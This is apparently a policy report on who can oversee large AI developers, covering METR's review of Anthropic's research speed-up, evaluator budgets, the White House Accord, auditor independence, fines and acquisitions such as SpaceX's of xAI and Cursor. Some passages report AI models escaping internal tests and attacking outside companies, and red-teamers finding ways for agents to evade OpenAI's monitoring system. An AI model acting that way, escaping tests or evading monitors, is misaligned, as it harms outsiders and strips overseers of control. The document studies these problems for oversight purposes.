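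If a developer's models improve much faster than before, outsiders have less time to notice a problem and respond. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that the company's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is rough, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

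Part of the evidence that AI progress has sped up is public. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

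The rest of the case is mostly secret. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration, so readers can't judge this question, one of the most important, for themselves.

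Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, since a full account could help competitors speed up too. But officials can read the evidence in confidence, so this reason doesn't justify withholding it from them. Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would not require the company's consent.

Even with the redactions, the public learned something it could not have learned from Anthropic alone. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought the true figure was probably lower but could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public wording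 left out how close the figure was to two, though it wasn't false.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, citing what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. The timing doesn't prove that the review changed Anthropic's assessment.

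Outsiders therefore mostly see only the documents and data that a developer chooses to show them. METR saw a great deal because Anthropic gave it access. But large companies also have thousands of employees who can talk. On September 29, presumably without OpenAI's approval, the *New York Times* revealed that the company's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before any of its models attacked outsiders (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

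The largest developers have not been the most closed to evaluators. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, all large developers. This partly reflects METR's interest in the most capable models, and access varies. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but found that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

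### Few inspectors and small budgets

METR had the equivalent of one person at Anthropic for about every 2,100 employees. Government evaluators are also small. The UK's AI Security Institute reported funding of about £66 million a year in 2025 and had more than 100 technical staff. The US equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Congress allotted up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024, which would pay for about 40 people at $250,000 each.

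Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026, nearly $10 billion, works out at about $4.5 million an hour. At that rate, Anthropic spends more on computing in a day than any of these overseers has to work with.

| Overseer | Funding | Time Anthropic takes to spend as much on computing |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year (roughly $88 million) | 19 hours |
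| CAISI's predecessor, 2024 | Up to $10 million | 2 hours |
| METR | About $71 million, raised in six months of 2026 | 16 hours |

The government figures are old, but the conclusion would hold even if they were ten times higher. The gap in hardware is similar. Isambard-AI, a public British supercomputer, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and draws about five megawatts. SpaceX's two main AI sites have about 200 times that capacity.

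These comparisons make overseers look weaker than they are, because checking a model takes far less computing than training one. Access to a developer's systems can also matter more than the number of staff an overseer has. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade it, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every such run of its most capable models. In March, one METR employee had found new weaknesses in Anthropic's equivalent system, also in three weeks.

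However, finding a flaw is much easier than showing that none are left. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra warned that the science of auditing lagged behind the talk about it. Developers don't make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model can do well on a benchmark for good behaviour because its training taught it to pass. A larger staff would help with these problems only slowly.

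The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, raised a similar problem with a proposed federal framework for frontier AI. The framework relied on tests that did not exist and left CAISI to develop them later with the companies it would be testing. The companies' help may make the tests better informed, but it may also lead to tests that the companies expect to pass.

The overseers also depend on one another. METR works with the UK institute, belongs to a US government consortium on AI safety and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. This spreads scarce expertise, but a developer with several overseers may have fewer independent checks than it appears to. If METR's methods fail to detect a problem, the governments that rely on its advice may miss it too.

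### The White House Accord

The US government's main response to the escapes of 2026 was to ask developers to set up more checks themselves. On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. They were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described its four layers of control:

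1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves during training and use, including whether it hacks into systems it shouldn't.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives reports from the teams and auditors.

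The accord originally had no dates, but the companies agreed to some in December, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each should have formed the internal team, hired an auditor and announced a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of its board committee.

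The companies are thus due to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors will check. They also write those standards themselves. No rule sets a deadline for the audit or requires the findings to be published. An auditor could report a serious fault to the board committee and the company could do nothing, without anyone else outside the company hearing of it.

The accord has no penalties either. President Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks treated it as an achievement in its own right. A company that falsely claims in public to follow the accord might face a case for deceiving customers or investors, but the deception would be hard to prove while the audit results stay private.

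The accord could still be useful. A board member who receives a written warning can't later claim ignorance, and a court might order the company to hand the warning over. The signatories also left open the possibility of making the measures law. If that happened, the teams and reporting lines would already be in place, and the legislature could add deadlines, publication requirements and fines.

### Auditors with very few clients

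The accord requires an independent auditor without defining independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that it also doesn't say who is qualified or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could test only what the developer wants tested and write a favourable report. It could even assess controls it had helped to design. These omissions are real, although Desai runs a company that sells this kind of audit and would gain from stricter rules on who may offer it.

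Having few clients makes the problem worse. An auditor that worked for all six signatories, earned the same fee from each and had no other business would get 16.7% of its income from each client. The international ethics code for accountants treats a fee share above 15% from one publicly traded client, two years in a row, as a threat to independence that calls for an outside review. After five such years, the accountant normally has to give up the client. The AI auditor would exceed 15% with every client, and one that specialized in two of the signatories would be far above it.

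There is good evidence that who pays an auditor affects what the auditor reports. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above the limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that pollution was within the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

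A similar pool would suit AI, since six large companies could fund it easily and a government could assign the auditors. But a smokestack reading is much easier to recheck than a judgement about whether a model is safe. Gujarat's regulator could also act on the audits by punishing factories.

Donors could pay for oversight instead. METR is funded by donors and takes no money from Anthropic, but Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can end its access at any time. Some METR employees also have close social ties to people at AI companies, and METR works from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. METR disclosed these ties itself, but an accountant with similar ties might have to step aside.

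METR has behaved better than one would expect from this list. In May 2026, it publicly said that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not "adequately" support its conclusion. Among other faults, METR found that a staff survey behind the argument had too small a sample and badly framed questions. Anthropic then gave METR more access. This one response doesn't show what would happen if an evaluator's finding threatened a major release.

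Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) addressed part of the problem by stating that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. In December 2025 the two had announced a joint business group to help companies adopt Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture is too big to need Anthropic's audit fees, but a bad audit would hurt its business of helping companies adopt Claude, and limits on fees alone would not prevent that conflict of interest.

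### When a government needs its supplier

A government that depends on a company can be reluctant to enforce rules against it, even if inspectors see everything. The clearest example is SpaceX, which now owns xAI. In June 2025, before the two companies combined, Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's federal contracts during a quarrel with Musk. Officials reviewed the contracts and concluded that most were vital to the Defense Department and NASA, the *Wall Street Journal* reported the following month. A dispute over a Grok model could now involve a company that the government relies on to launch astronauts and military satellites, which could make officials more cautious about confronting it even though the rockets have nothing to do with AI.

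Dependence on AI is growing. On the morning of the accord, Trump unveiled America.gov, an AI-powered portal to federal services. The more agencies build on one company's models, the more a regulator would disrupt their work by shutting those models down.

It is hard to tell, though, how much of Washington's restraint comes from dependence. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president openly preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Trump treats American dominance in AI as part of his legacy. A government with these views might leave developers alone even if it used none of their products, and needing a supplier would not necessarily stop a government with other views from regulating it.

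### Orders, lawsuits and fines

In June 2026, the US government showed that it could act quickly against a leading developer. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for sharing advanced models with the government. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, that voluntary frameworks were not enough and the government needed the power to block dangerous releases. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

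This is strong evidence that governments can use severe penalties on large developers. But Anthropic was a convenient target. Basu calls Amodei a bogeyman for the president's supporters, and competing models from OpenAI and Google were still available while Anthropic's were not. The government might have hesitated to penalize a political ally or its only supplier. How easily Anthropic can be replaced depends more on how many rivals it has than on how large it is.

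The order is less reassuring as an example of oversight. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the administration has not published the rules of its framework for frontier models, which has annoyed smaller laboratories. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether a model went back on sale because it had become safer or because the company had struck a deal. Officials could also use the same power to punish a developer for its politics. Developers will take such a power seriously, but it makes them safer only if they have to improve their safety practices to avoid its use.

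California instead sued OpenAI on November 16 over the July attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times* in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The state sued even though OpenAI has its headquarters there and brings it jobs and tax revenue. A federal government that depends on a developer therefore can't protect it from every other authority.

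A lawsuit can also force a developer to disclose information. If the case goes ahead, California can demand internal documents and question executives under oath, which METR could not do. But lawsuits are slow and usually follow harm. California filed about four months after the attack and may wait years for a judgment. By then, OpenAI will have replaced the models involved several times.

The European Union has the most explicit powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the AI Act, restrict their sale and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations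 of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month.

The Act bases fines on turnover from the previous financial year, so a fast-growing developer pays less relative to its current revenue. At Anthropic's latest rate of $68 billion a year, a 3% fine would be about $2 billion, or 11 days' revenue. But Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold in a year. A 3% fine based on the earlier quarter, annualized, would be about $170 million, which is less than one day's revenue at the latest rate. Evidence from banks suggests that failures may be most likely during such fast growth.

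Whether a fine deters depends on its size F, the chance q that the company has to pay it, and the gain G from breaking the rule. A company that cares only about money will comply if

q × F > G

If skipping a safety test earns a developer an extra $100 million, a 5% chance of paying a maximum fine of $2 billion cancels the gain. If the maximum is $170 million, the chance has to be 59%, which few regulators could achieve with so little staff.

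Restricting sales would hurt more than a fine. If a fifth of Anthropic's revenue came from the EU, about eight weeks without European sales would cost it as much as a $2 billion fine. The restriction would also cut off European businesses that use Claude, and they would complain. The Commission may have trouble restricting sales at all, because some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers the internal tests from which the models escaped. These powers are months old, and no one knows yet how willing the Commission is to use them.

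### The case that giants are easier to supervise

The opposite view is that a few large companies are much easier to supervise than a crowd of small ones. Part of the reason is simple arithmetic. An overseer has to learn how each developer works before it can judge any of that developer's models. If f is the number of hours this takes per developer, v the hours needed to check one model, N the number of developers and M the number of models, the total work is

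T = N × f + M × v

Suppose overseers need 1,000 hours to get to know each developer (f) and 200 hours to review each model (v), and the industry releases 50 models. The work takes 15,000 hours if five developers make all the models, and 60,000 if 50 developers make one each. The totals would be equal only if each of the five large developers took ten times as long to get to know as a small one. That is possible for a conglomerate with dozens of units and several safety committees, but it seems less likely for a company like Anthropic, which has no parent and a narrower business.

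Large developers are also hard to hide. They have known addresses, gigawatt data centres, journalists who follow them and, if listed on a stock exchange, duties to disclose. A small group renting chips under a subsidiary's name could train a dangerous model without any regulator knowing the group exists. Because overseers can't ask for access to a developer they don't know about, secrecy is a worse problem among small developers than large ones.

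Large companies have more to lose, too. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) explained why this affects how careful they are. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs others $1 billion, and could halve that chance. The precaution would prevent $50 million of expected harm. A start-up with only $20 million in assets can't pay the full damages, so the precaution reduces its expected payout by just $1 million, and it won't spend more than that. A developer that could pay the full damages would be willing to spend up to $50 million.

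Shavell's argument is strongest for moderate accidents. If a model helped to cause a pandemic that cost $10 trillion, no developer could pay, not even Alphabet. Overseers have to prevent disasters on that scale, because the threat of damages would do little to deter developers.

Overseers can't reach some developers for other reasons. The US government could make Anthropic withdraw its models because Anthropic controls who uses them, but the same order could not have recalled an open-weight model. The Commerce Department can't order DeepSeek to halt a training run in China, though the Chinese government can. Aggressive oversight of the visible American companies might therefore push some customers towards developers that their governments can't supervise.

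This last part of the case depends more on where a company is based and whether it keeps control of its model than on size. Alibaba is huge but foreign, and Meta, which employs tens of thousands of people, has published the parameters of powerful models. A small American start-up that runs its model on its own servers is as easy to compel as Anthropic, and probably less able to fight in court. When developers are larger, an overseer has fewer companies to learn about and more money to claim, but each company can afford better lawyers and more lobbyists, and shutting one down disrupts more people.

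Small developers may also need less watching. If only the five largest developers can train models capable of breaking out of a test and attacking other companies, an overseer can ignore most of the other 45 and avoid most of the 60,000 hours. More of them need watching as capable models get cheaper to train. DeepSeek trained V3 on only 2,048 chips, and an overseer that had planned its work around the largest American data centres would not have been monitoring it.

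## What an acquisition does to safety commitments

An overseer who has learned how a developer works may have to start again when the developer gets a new owner. The new owner can move the safety staff, rewrite the release rules and combine the developer's accounts with its own. SpaceX made two such deals in 2026, merging with xAI in February and buying Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, in August.

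### What a new owner can alter

A deal's effects depend on its legal form. In a full purchase, the buyer owns the whole developer. A minority investor owns part of it, usually without control. In a hire-and-license deal, a company hires a start-up's staff and licenses its technology without buying the start-up.

| | Full purchase | Minority stake | Hire-and-license deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the safety staff | The buyer or its new subsidiary | The developer | The buyer employs those it hires, and the start-up keeps the rest |
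| Who can stop a release | The buyer | The developer, unless a contract gives the investor a say | Each company, for its own products |
| Which published commitments survive | Those that the law requires or the buyer chooses to keep | All of them, in principle | The start-up's, though it may lack the staff to honour them |
| Who answers for past models | The developer, and the buyer too if the two legally merge | The developer | The start-up, and perhaps the buyer |
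| What the public learns | What the buyer has to disclose, often for the whole group | About as much as before | Often only what the two companies announce |

Liability is more complicated than the table shows. A parent company that keeps the developer as a separate subsidiary is partly protected from the developer's debts. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a pollution case, the US Supreme Court held that a parent is not liable merely because it owns a subsidiary, but is liable for its own actions. This gives a parent's lawyers a reason to keep its executives out of release decisions, even when closer supervision would make the developer safer.

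A new owner can withdraw a voluntary pledge by editing a web page, but legal duties are harder to drop. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with civil penalties for violations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) explains that developers must also publish a report before releasing a new model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical incidents. These duties continue after a sale. But the developer still decides most of what goes into its framework, so a new owner can weaken it as long as it publishes the new version.

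Even a minority investor can get around a developer's controls. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest outside investor, once had a joint board that reviewed major releases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval, and Microsoft later confirmed this.

### xAI's policies, staff and disclosures

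SpaceX's merger with xAI on February 2, 2026, valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, according to Gerut's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (2026). xAI accounted for about a fifth of that.

The merger is a poor test of what a new owner does, because Musk ran both companies beforehand, so the person with the final say over a Grok release probably stayed the same. xAI had also stopped being a benefit corporation, with a stated purpose of benefiting society as well as its shareholders, in May 2024, long before the merger. The Future of Life Institute notes that xAI gave up this safeguard quietly and was still claiming the status in court a year later.

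xAI's published policy did change after the merger. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated December 30, set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. These were loose limits. If a model answers 5% of restricted questions and each rewording counts as an independent attempt, someone who asks in 20 different ways has a 64% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). But the limits at least gave outsiders something definite to check.

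The next version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on June 30. Its sections on risk contain neither limit and name no safety benchmark. Instead, xAI promises to proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. In other respects the new version is stricter. xAI added large-scale manipulation to its main risks and promised a full risk assessment at least once a year. Its security goal now covers government-backed thieves, while in the December version xAI claimed only to stop non-state ones.

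The merger may have had little to do with these changes. Footnotes in the June version cite the EU's code of practice for AI developers as the source of its risk categories, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers about a month later. xAI had also started dropping specific limits in August 2025, before the merger.

Much less is public about the safety staff. Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026) mentions a series of job cuts and restructurings at Musk's AI venture, and in March Musk posted that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". Neither distinguishes safety staff from other employees.

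Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, claims that the company fired him after he repeatedly raised safety concerns about Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. He left in September 2025, five months before the merger, but when he sued in June 2026 he named SpaceX as well as xAI, as 凤凰网's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026) reported. New Mexico has also sued both companies, along with X and Musk. According to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026), the state alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children and that the defendants ignored warnings from staff. If these claims succeed, victims may be able to collect from a much richer company than xAI was. But naming a parent company in a lawsuit doesn't make it liable, and *Bestfoods* suggests that the plaintiffs may need to show what SpaceX itself did.

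Financial disclosure improved more clearly, although more because of SpaceX's stock-market listing than the merger. SpaceX disclosed information that xAI, as a private company, could have kept to itself. In its prospectus, SpaceX warned that investigations into sexually abusive images from xAI could cost it access to some markets, according to Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reported that the company listed Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes as risks and had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about Grok's images.

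The prospectus still had gaps. SOC Investment Group, which represents investors, complained that SpaceX had left out Musk's post about rebuilding xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. Securities law is meant to make companies tell investors what might cost them money, so a company can comply without publishing any test results or the size of its safety team.

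### Whether the merger explains xAI's fall in the safety index

xAI's fall from fourth to seventh place in the safety index followed the merger, but several other things also changed between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions.

The ranking exaggerates xAI's fall. In Winter 2025, the developers in fourth to eighth place were within 0.19 points of each other. Meta then improved so much that xAI would have dropped to fifth even if its own score hadn't changed.

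A difference-in-differences comparison is a better test. xAI lost 0.52 points, while the other seven developers in both editions lost an average of 0.11, so the merger might explain about 0.41 points of xAI's fall. But DeepSeek lost 0.55 points without a merger. Even if the merger had no effect, there would be about a one-in-four chance that xAI had one of the two largest falls among the eight developers.

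| Domain | xAI, Winter 2025 | xAI, Summer 2026 | DeepSeek, Winter 2025 | DeepSeek, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | D | D- | D | F |
| Current Harms | F | F | D+ | D- |
| Safety Frameworks | D+ | D | F | F |
| Existential Safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and Accountability | D | F | D | F |
| Information Sharing | C | D | C- | D- |
| Overall score | 1.17 | 0.65 | 1.02 | 0.47 |

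xAI's largest falls were in Governance and Accountability and in Information Sharing. In the first of these, DeepSeek and Z.ai also went from a D to an F, so the reviewers may simply have become stricter with companies that publish little. One of the seven reviewers was new. In Information Sharing, xAI lost credit for skipping the survey.

The grade for safety frameworks is even weaker evidence against the merger. xAI's grade fell from a D+ to a D in Summer 2026, but SpaceX can't have weakened the document that the institute gave its reviewers. They received xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), which xAI published in August 2025, more than five months before the merger.

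To blame the merger with any confidence, the institute would need xAI's answers to the same survey before and after it, monthly figures for safety staff, and a dated record of who approved each release. A simpler first step would be to have the same reviewers grade the evidence from both editions again, with the companies' names and the dates removed. If xAI's scores still fell further than DeepSeek's, the institute would then need to find out whether SpaceX had caused the decline, for example by moving testers to other work or telling xAI not to answer the survey. The departures that led Musk to rebuild xAI could have lowered its scores under any owner.

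### From Cursor to Grok Build

SpaceX's second deal, the purchase of Cursor, began as a partnership. In April 2026 the two companies agreed to develop coding tools together, and SpaceX got the option to buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for their joint work, according to Crowdfund Insider's *SpaceX Completes Acquisition of Cursor, Advancing AI Compute Strategy*. The purchase closed on August 14. The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* reported that Cursor kept its name and its legal entity, Anysphere, and announced no change of leadership.

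Cursor kept its name until November 30, when it became Grok Build, according to Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). SpaceX put its own terminal-based coding tool under the same brand. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) explains that both products now run on Cursor's agent harness, the software through which a model edits files and runs commands. A security flaw in the harness could therefore affect users of both.

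SpaceX promoted the new version mainly for its speed and lower memory use. 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026) reported that a small team had used AI agents to rewrite the window for managing agents in weeks instead of months, and that the new window could run dozens or even hundreds of agents in parallel. With so many agents running, it matters more who checks what they do. xAI's June framework predates the purchase and covers xAI's own frontier models. It leaves unclear whether the same rules apply to models that Cursor trained, whose origins raise separate problems.

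The legal names are also hard to follow. xAI LLC issued the June framework, but Grok's users have a contract with SpaceXAI LLC, according to the *Terms of Service* (2026) of SpaceXSI, the AI unit's latest brand. xAI LLC and SpaceXAI LLC may be the same company. If they aren't, the company that made the safety promises is not the one that deals with users.

OpenAI, one of Cursor's suppliers, gave the clearest response to SpaceX's acquisition of the company. Its contract let it cancel within a limited time if Cursor changed owners. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it intended to cut off Cursor's access to its models on November 12 and would not provide future ones. It doubted that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, and cited Musk's admission under oath that xAI had broken them.

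OpenAI also sells a competing coding tool, so safety may not have been its only motive. It has since let access continue past November 12 without announcing a new end date, and Grok Build's users can still choose models from other developers. Still, the clause gave OpenAI, an outsider, a reason to review how Cursor would use its models and the power to act on what it found. A government buying AI services could ask for a similar clause that would let it end the contract if a new owner dropped the safety commitments it had relied on.

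### Who answers for the models left behind

Hire-and-license deals can separate the people who understand a model from the company responsible for it. Three deals in 2024 did this in different ways.

In March 2024, Microsoft hired Inflection's co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan and most of its staff, and agreed to pay about $650 million, mostly to license Inflection's models, *The Information* reported. Inflection continued under a new chief executive and turned to business customers. It was one of the first seven companies to sign the White House's voluntary safety commitments, in 2023. In May, two months after losing most of its staff, it signed the commitments at the Seoul summit. Microsoft signed both sets too, but for its own models, so it took on no duty to keep Inflection's promises.

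In June, Amazon licensed Adept's technology and hired much of its team, including its chief executive, David Luan. Adept had already published open-weight models, including Fuyu-8B, which people could still download. If someone found a dangerous flaw in one of them, Adept would be the obvious company to warn users, but many of the people best able to understand the flaw would work for Amazon.

Only the third deal has led to major litigation over harm to users. In August, Google hired Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and some of its researchers. Google paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that included a license to Character.AI's technology, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. Most of Character.AI's staff stayed to run its chatbots.

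Two months later, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had killed himself in February after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Google replied that it was a separate company and had not designed or run the product.

In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. Garcia argued that Google had supplied a component of the product and knowingly helped Character.AI, since the founders had developed the underlying technology at Google and Character.AI used Google's cloud computing. Conway found these claims plausible enough to proceed, but did not rule on whether they were true. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no court decided how far Google was responsible.

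Setzer died six months before the hiring deal, so the case against Google rested largely on its earlier ties to Character.AI. The deal didn't protect Google from the lawsuit, but it may not have made Google liable either. A company that licensed a start-up's model without any earlier involvement might be much harder to sue for harm the model had already caused. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were less cautious than the court and counted the Character.AI lawsuits against Google DeepMind when they graded current harms.

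Character.AI could also still change its product. In November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, which a start-up left with almost no engineers might not manage.

These deals can also leave too little money for victims. Suppose a start-up receives a $600 million license fee and pays $550 million of it to its investors. If courts later award $200 million to people its models harmed, the start-up has only $50 million left from the deal. Victims might recover some of the payout by proving it was improper, but they would need another lawsuit. A buyer could avoid the problem by agreeing to cover such claims, or the start-up could keep part of the fee in reserve for a few years.

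### When developers buy their testers

Developers have also taken over companies that make tools for testing AI. In August 2025 Anthropic hired the founders and most of the team of Humanloop, whose software helped businesses evaluate AI models. Humanloop closed its service the following month. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo, whose tools help businesses find weaknesses in their own AI systems by attacking them.

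In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's AI testing body, chose the data company Scale AI as its first outside evaluator. Four months later, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Scale could still run sound tests, but Meta's competitors would have good reason not to show it their unreleased models.

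Buying a testing firm can improve a developer's own safety practice, but it leaves everyone else with fewer independent testers. If six firms of equal size test frontier models and a developer buys one, regulators and the other developers lose a sixth of the testing capacity until someone replaces it. Testing can also become less independent before any sale, because a company whose founders hope to sell it to OpenAI has a reason to avoid embarrassing OpenAI.

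However, the prospect of a profitable sale may encourage people to found companies that test AI models. Buyers that don't develop frontier models also create fewer conflicts of interest. Cisco bought the AI security firm Robust Intelligence in 2024, and Palo Alto Networks bought another, Protect AI, in 2025. Neither buyer competes with OpenAI or Anthropic to train the most capable models. Nonprofits such as METR have no shares to sell, though a developer can still hire their staff.

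In its Summer 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute began asking developers about their financial, governance and commercial ties to each outside evaluator. Its reviewers found that almost no developer had a truly independent review of its safety tests. When a developer pays an evaluator, that already compromises the evaluator's independence, and buying the evaluator is an extreme version of the same problem.

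### When a new owner might help

A weak developer can gain from joining a stronger company. The buyer can pay for security that the developer couldn't afford, apply its own review procedures and remove the pressure to release a model before its money runs out. xAI was under that kind of pressure. It had billions of dollars in debt and little revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026).

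SpaceX also has long experience with dangerous technology, but there is little sign yet that its caution about rocket launches has reached xAI. The parts of the June framework on judging risks and approving releases mention only xAI. SpaceX launched Grok 4.7 in September with what Deutscher's *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (2026) called safety upgrades, but xAI might have made these without the merger.

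Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 is a better example of inherited controls. DeepMind gained access to Google's security staff and systems, and one of the three councils named in its 2025 safety framework belongs to Google. But DeepMind's founders worried about advanced AI before the sale, and might have built similar controls with money from investors.

The same purchase shows how a commitment can lapse years later. DeepMind's founders obtained a promise that the military would never use their technology, according to *Time*. They then negotiated for years for more legal independence from Google, but the talks failed in 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* reported. In February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and the Future of Life Institute now lists Google DeepMind among the developers seeking defence partnerships.

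## Tracing and answering for models built by several companies

A model can pass through several companies without any of those companies being acquired. One company publishes it, another retrains it, and a third may sell the result without knowing where it came from. A model's lineage is the record of the earlier models, training data and modifications that went into it.

### From a base model to a branded product

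In a simple chain, four companies each do one step. Information tends to disappear at every step.

| Step | What the company does | What usually disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Trains a model from scratch and publishes its parameters | The full list of training data, and the tests the developer skipped |
| Fine-tuned version | Trains the base model further on its own examples | Assurance that the original safeguards still work, since the tests covered the earlier version |
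| Smaller model | Collects the fine-tuned model's answers and trains a cheaper model to imitate them | Any trace in the parameters, since the new model may not contain any of the old ones |
| Product | Puts the smaller model in an app under its own brand | The names of the other three companies |

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described this problem in a joint report with the House's committee on China. Someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on in other products, which are far harder to find than a piece of equipment.

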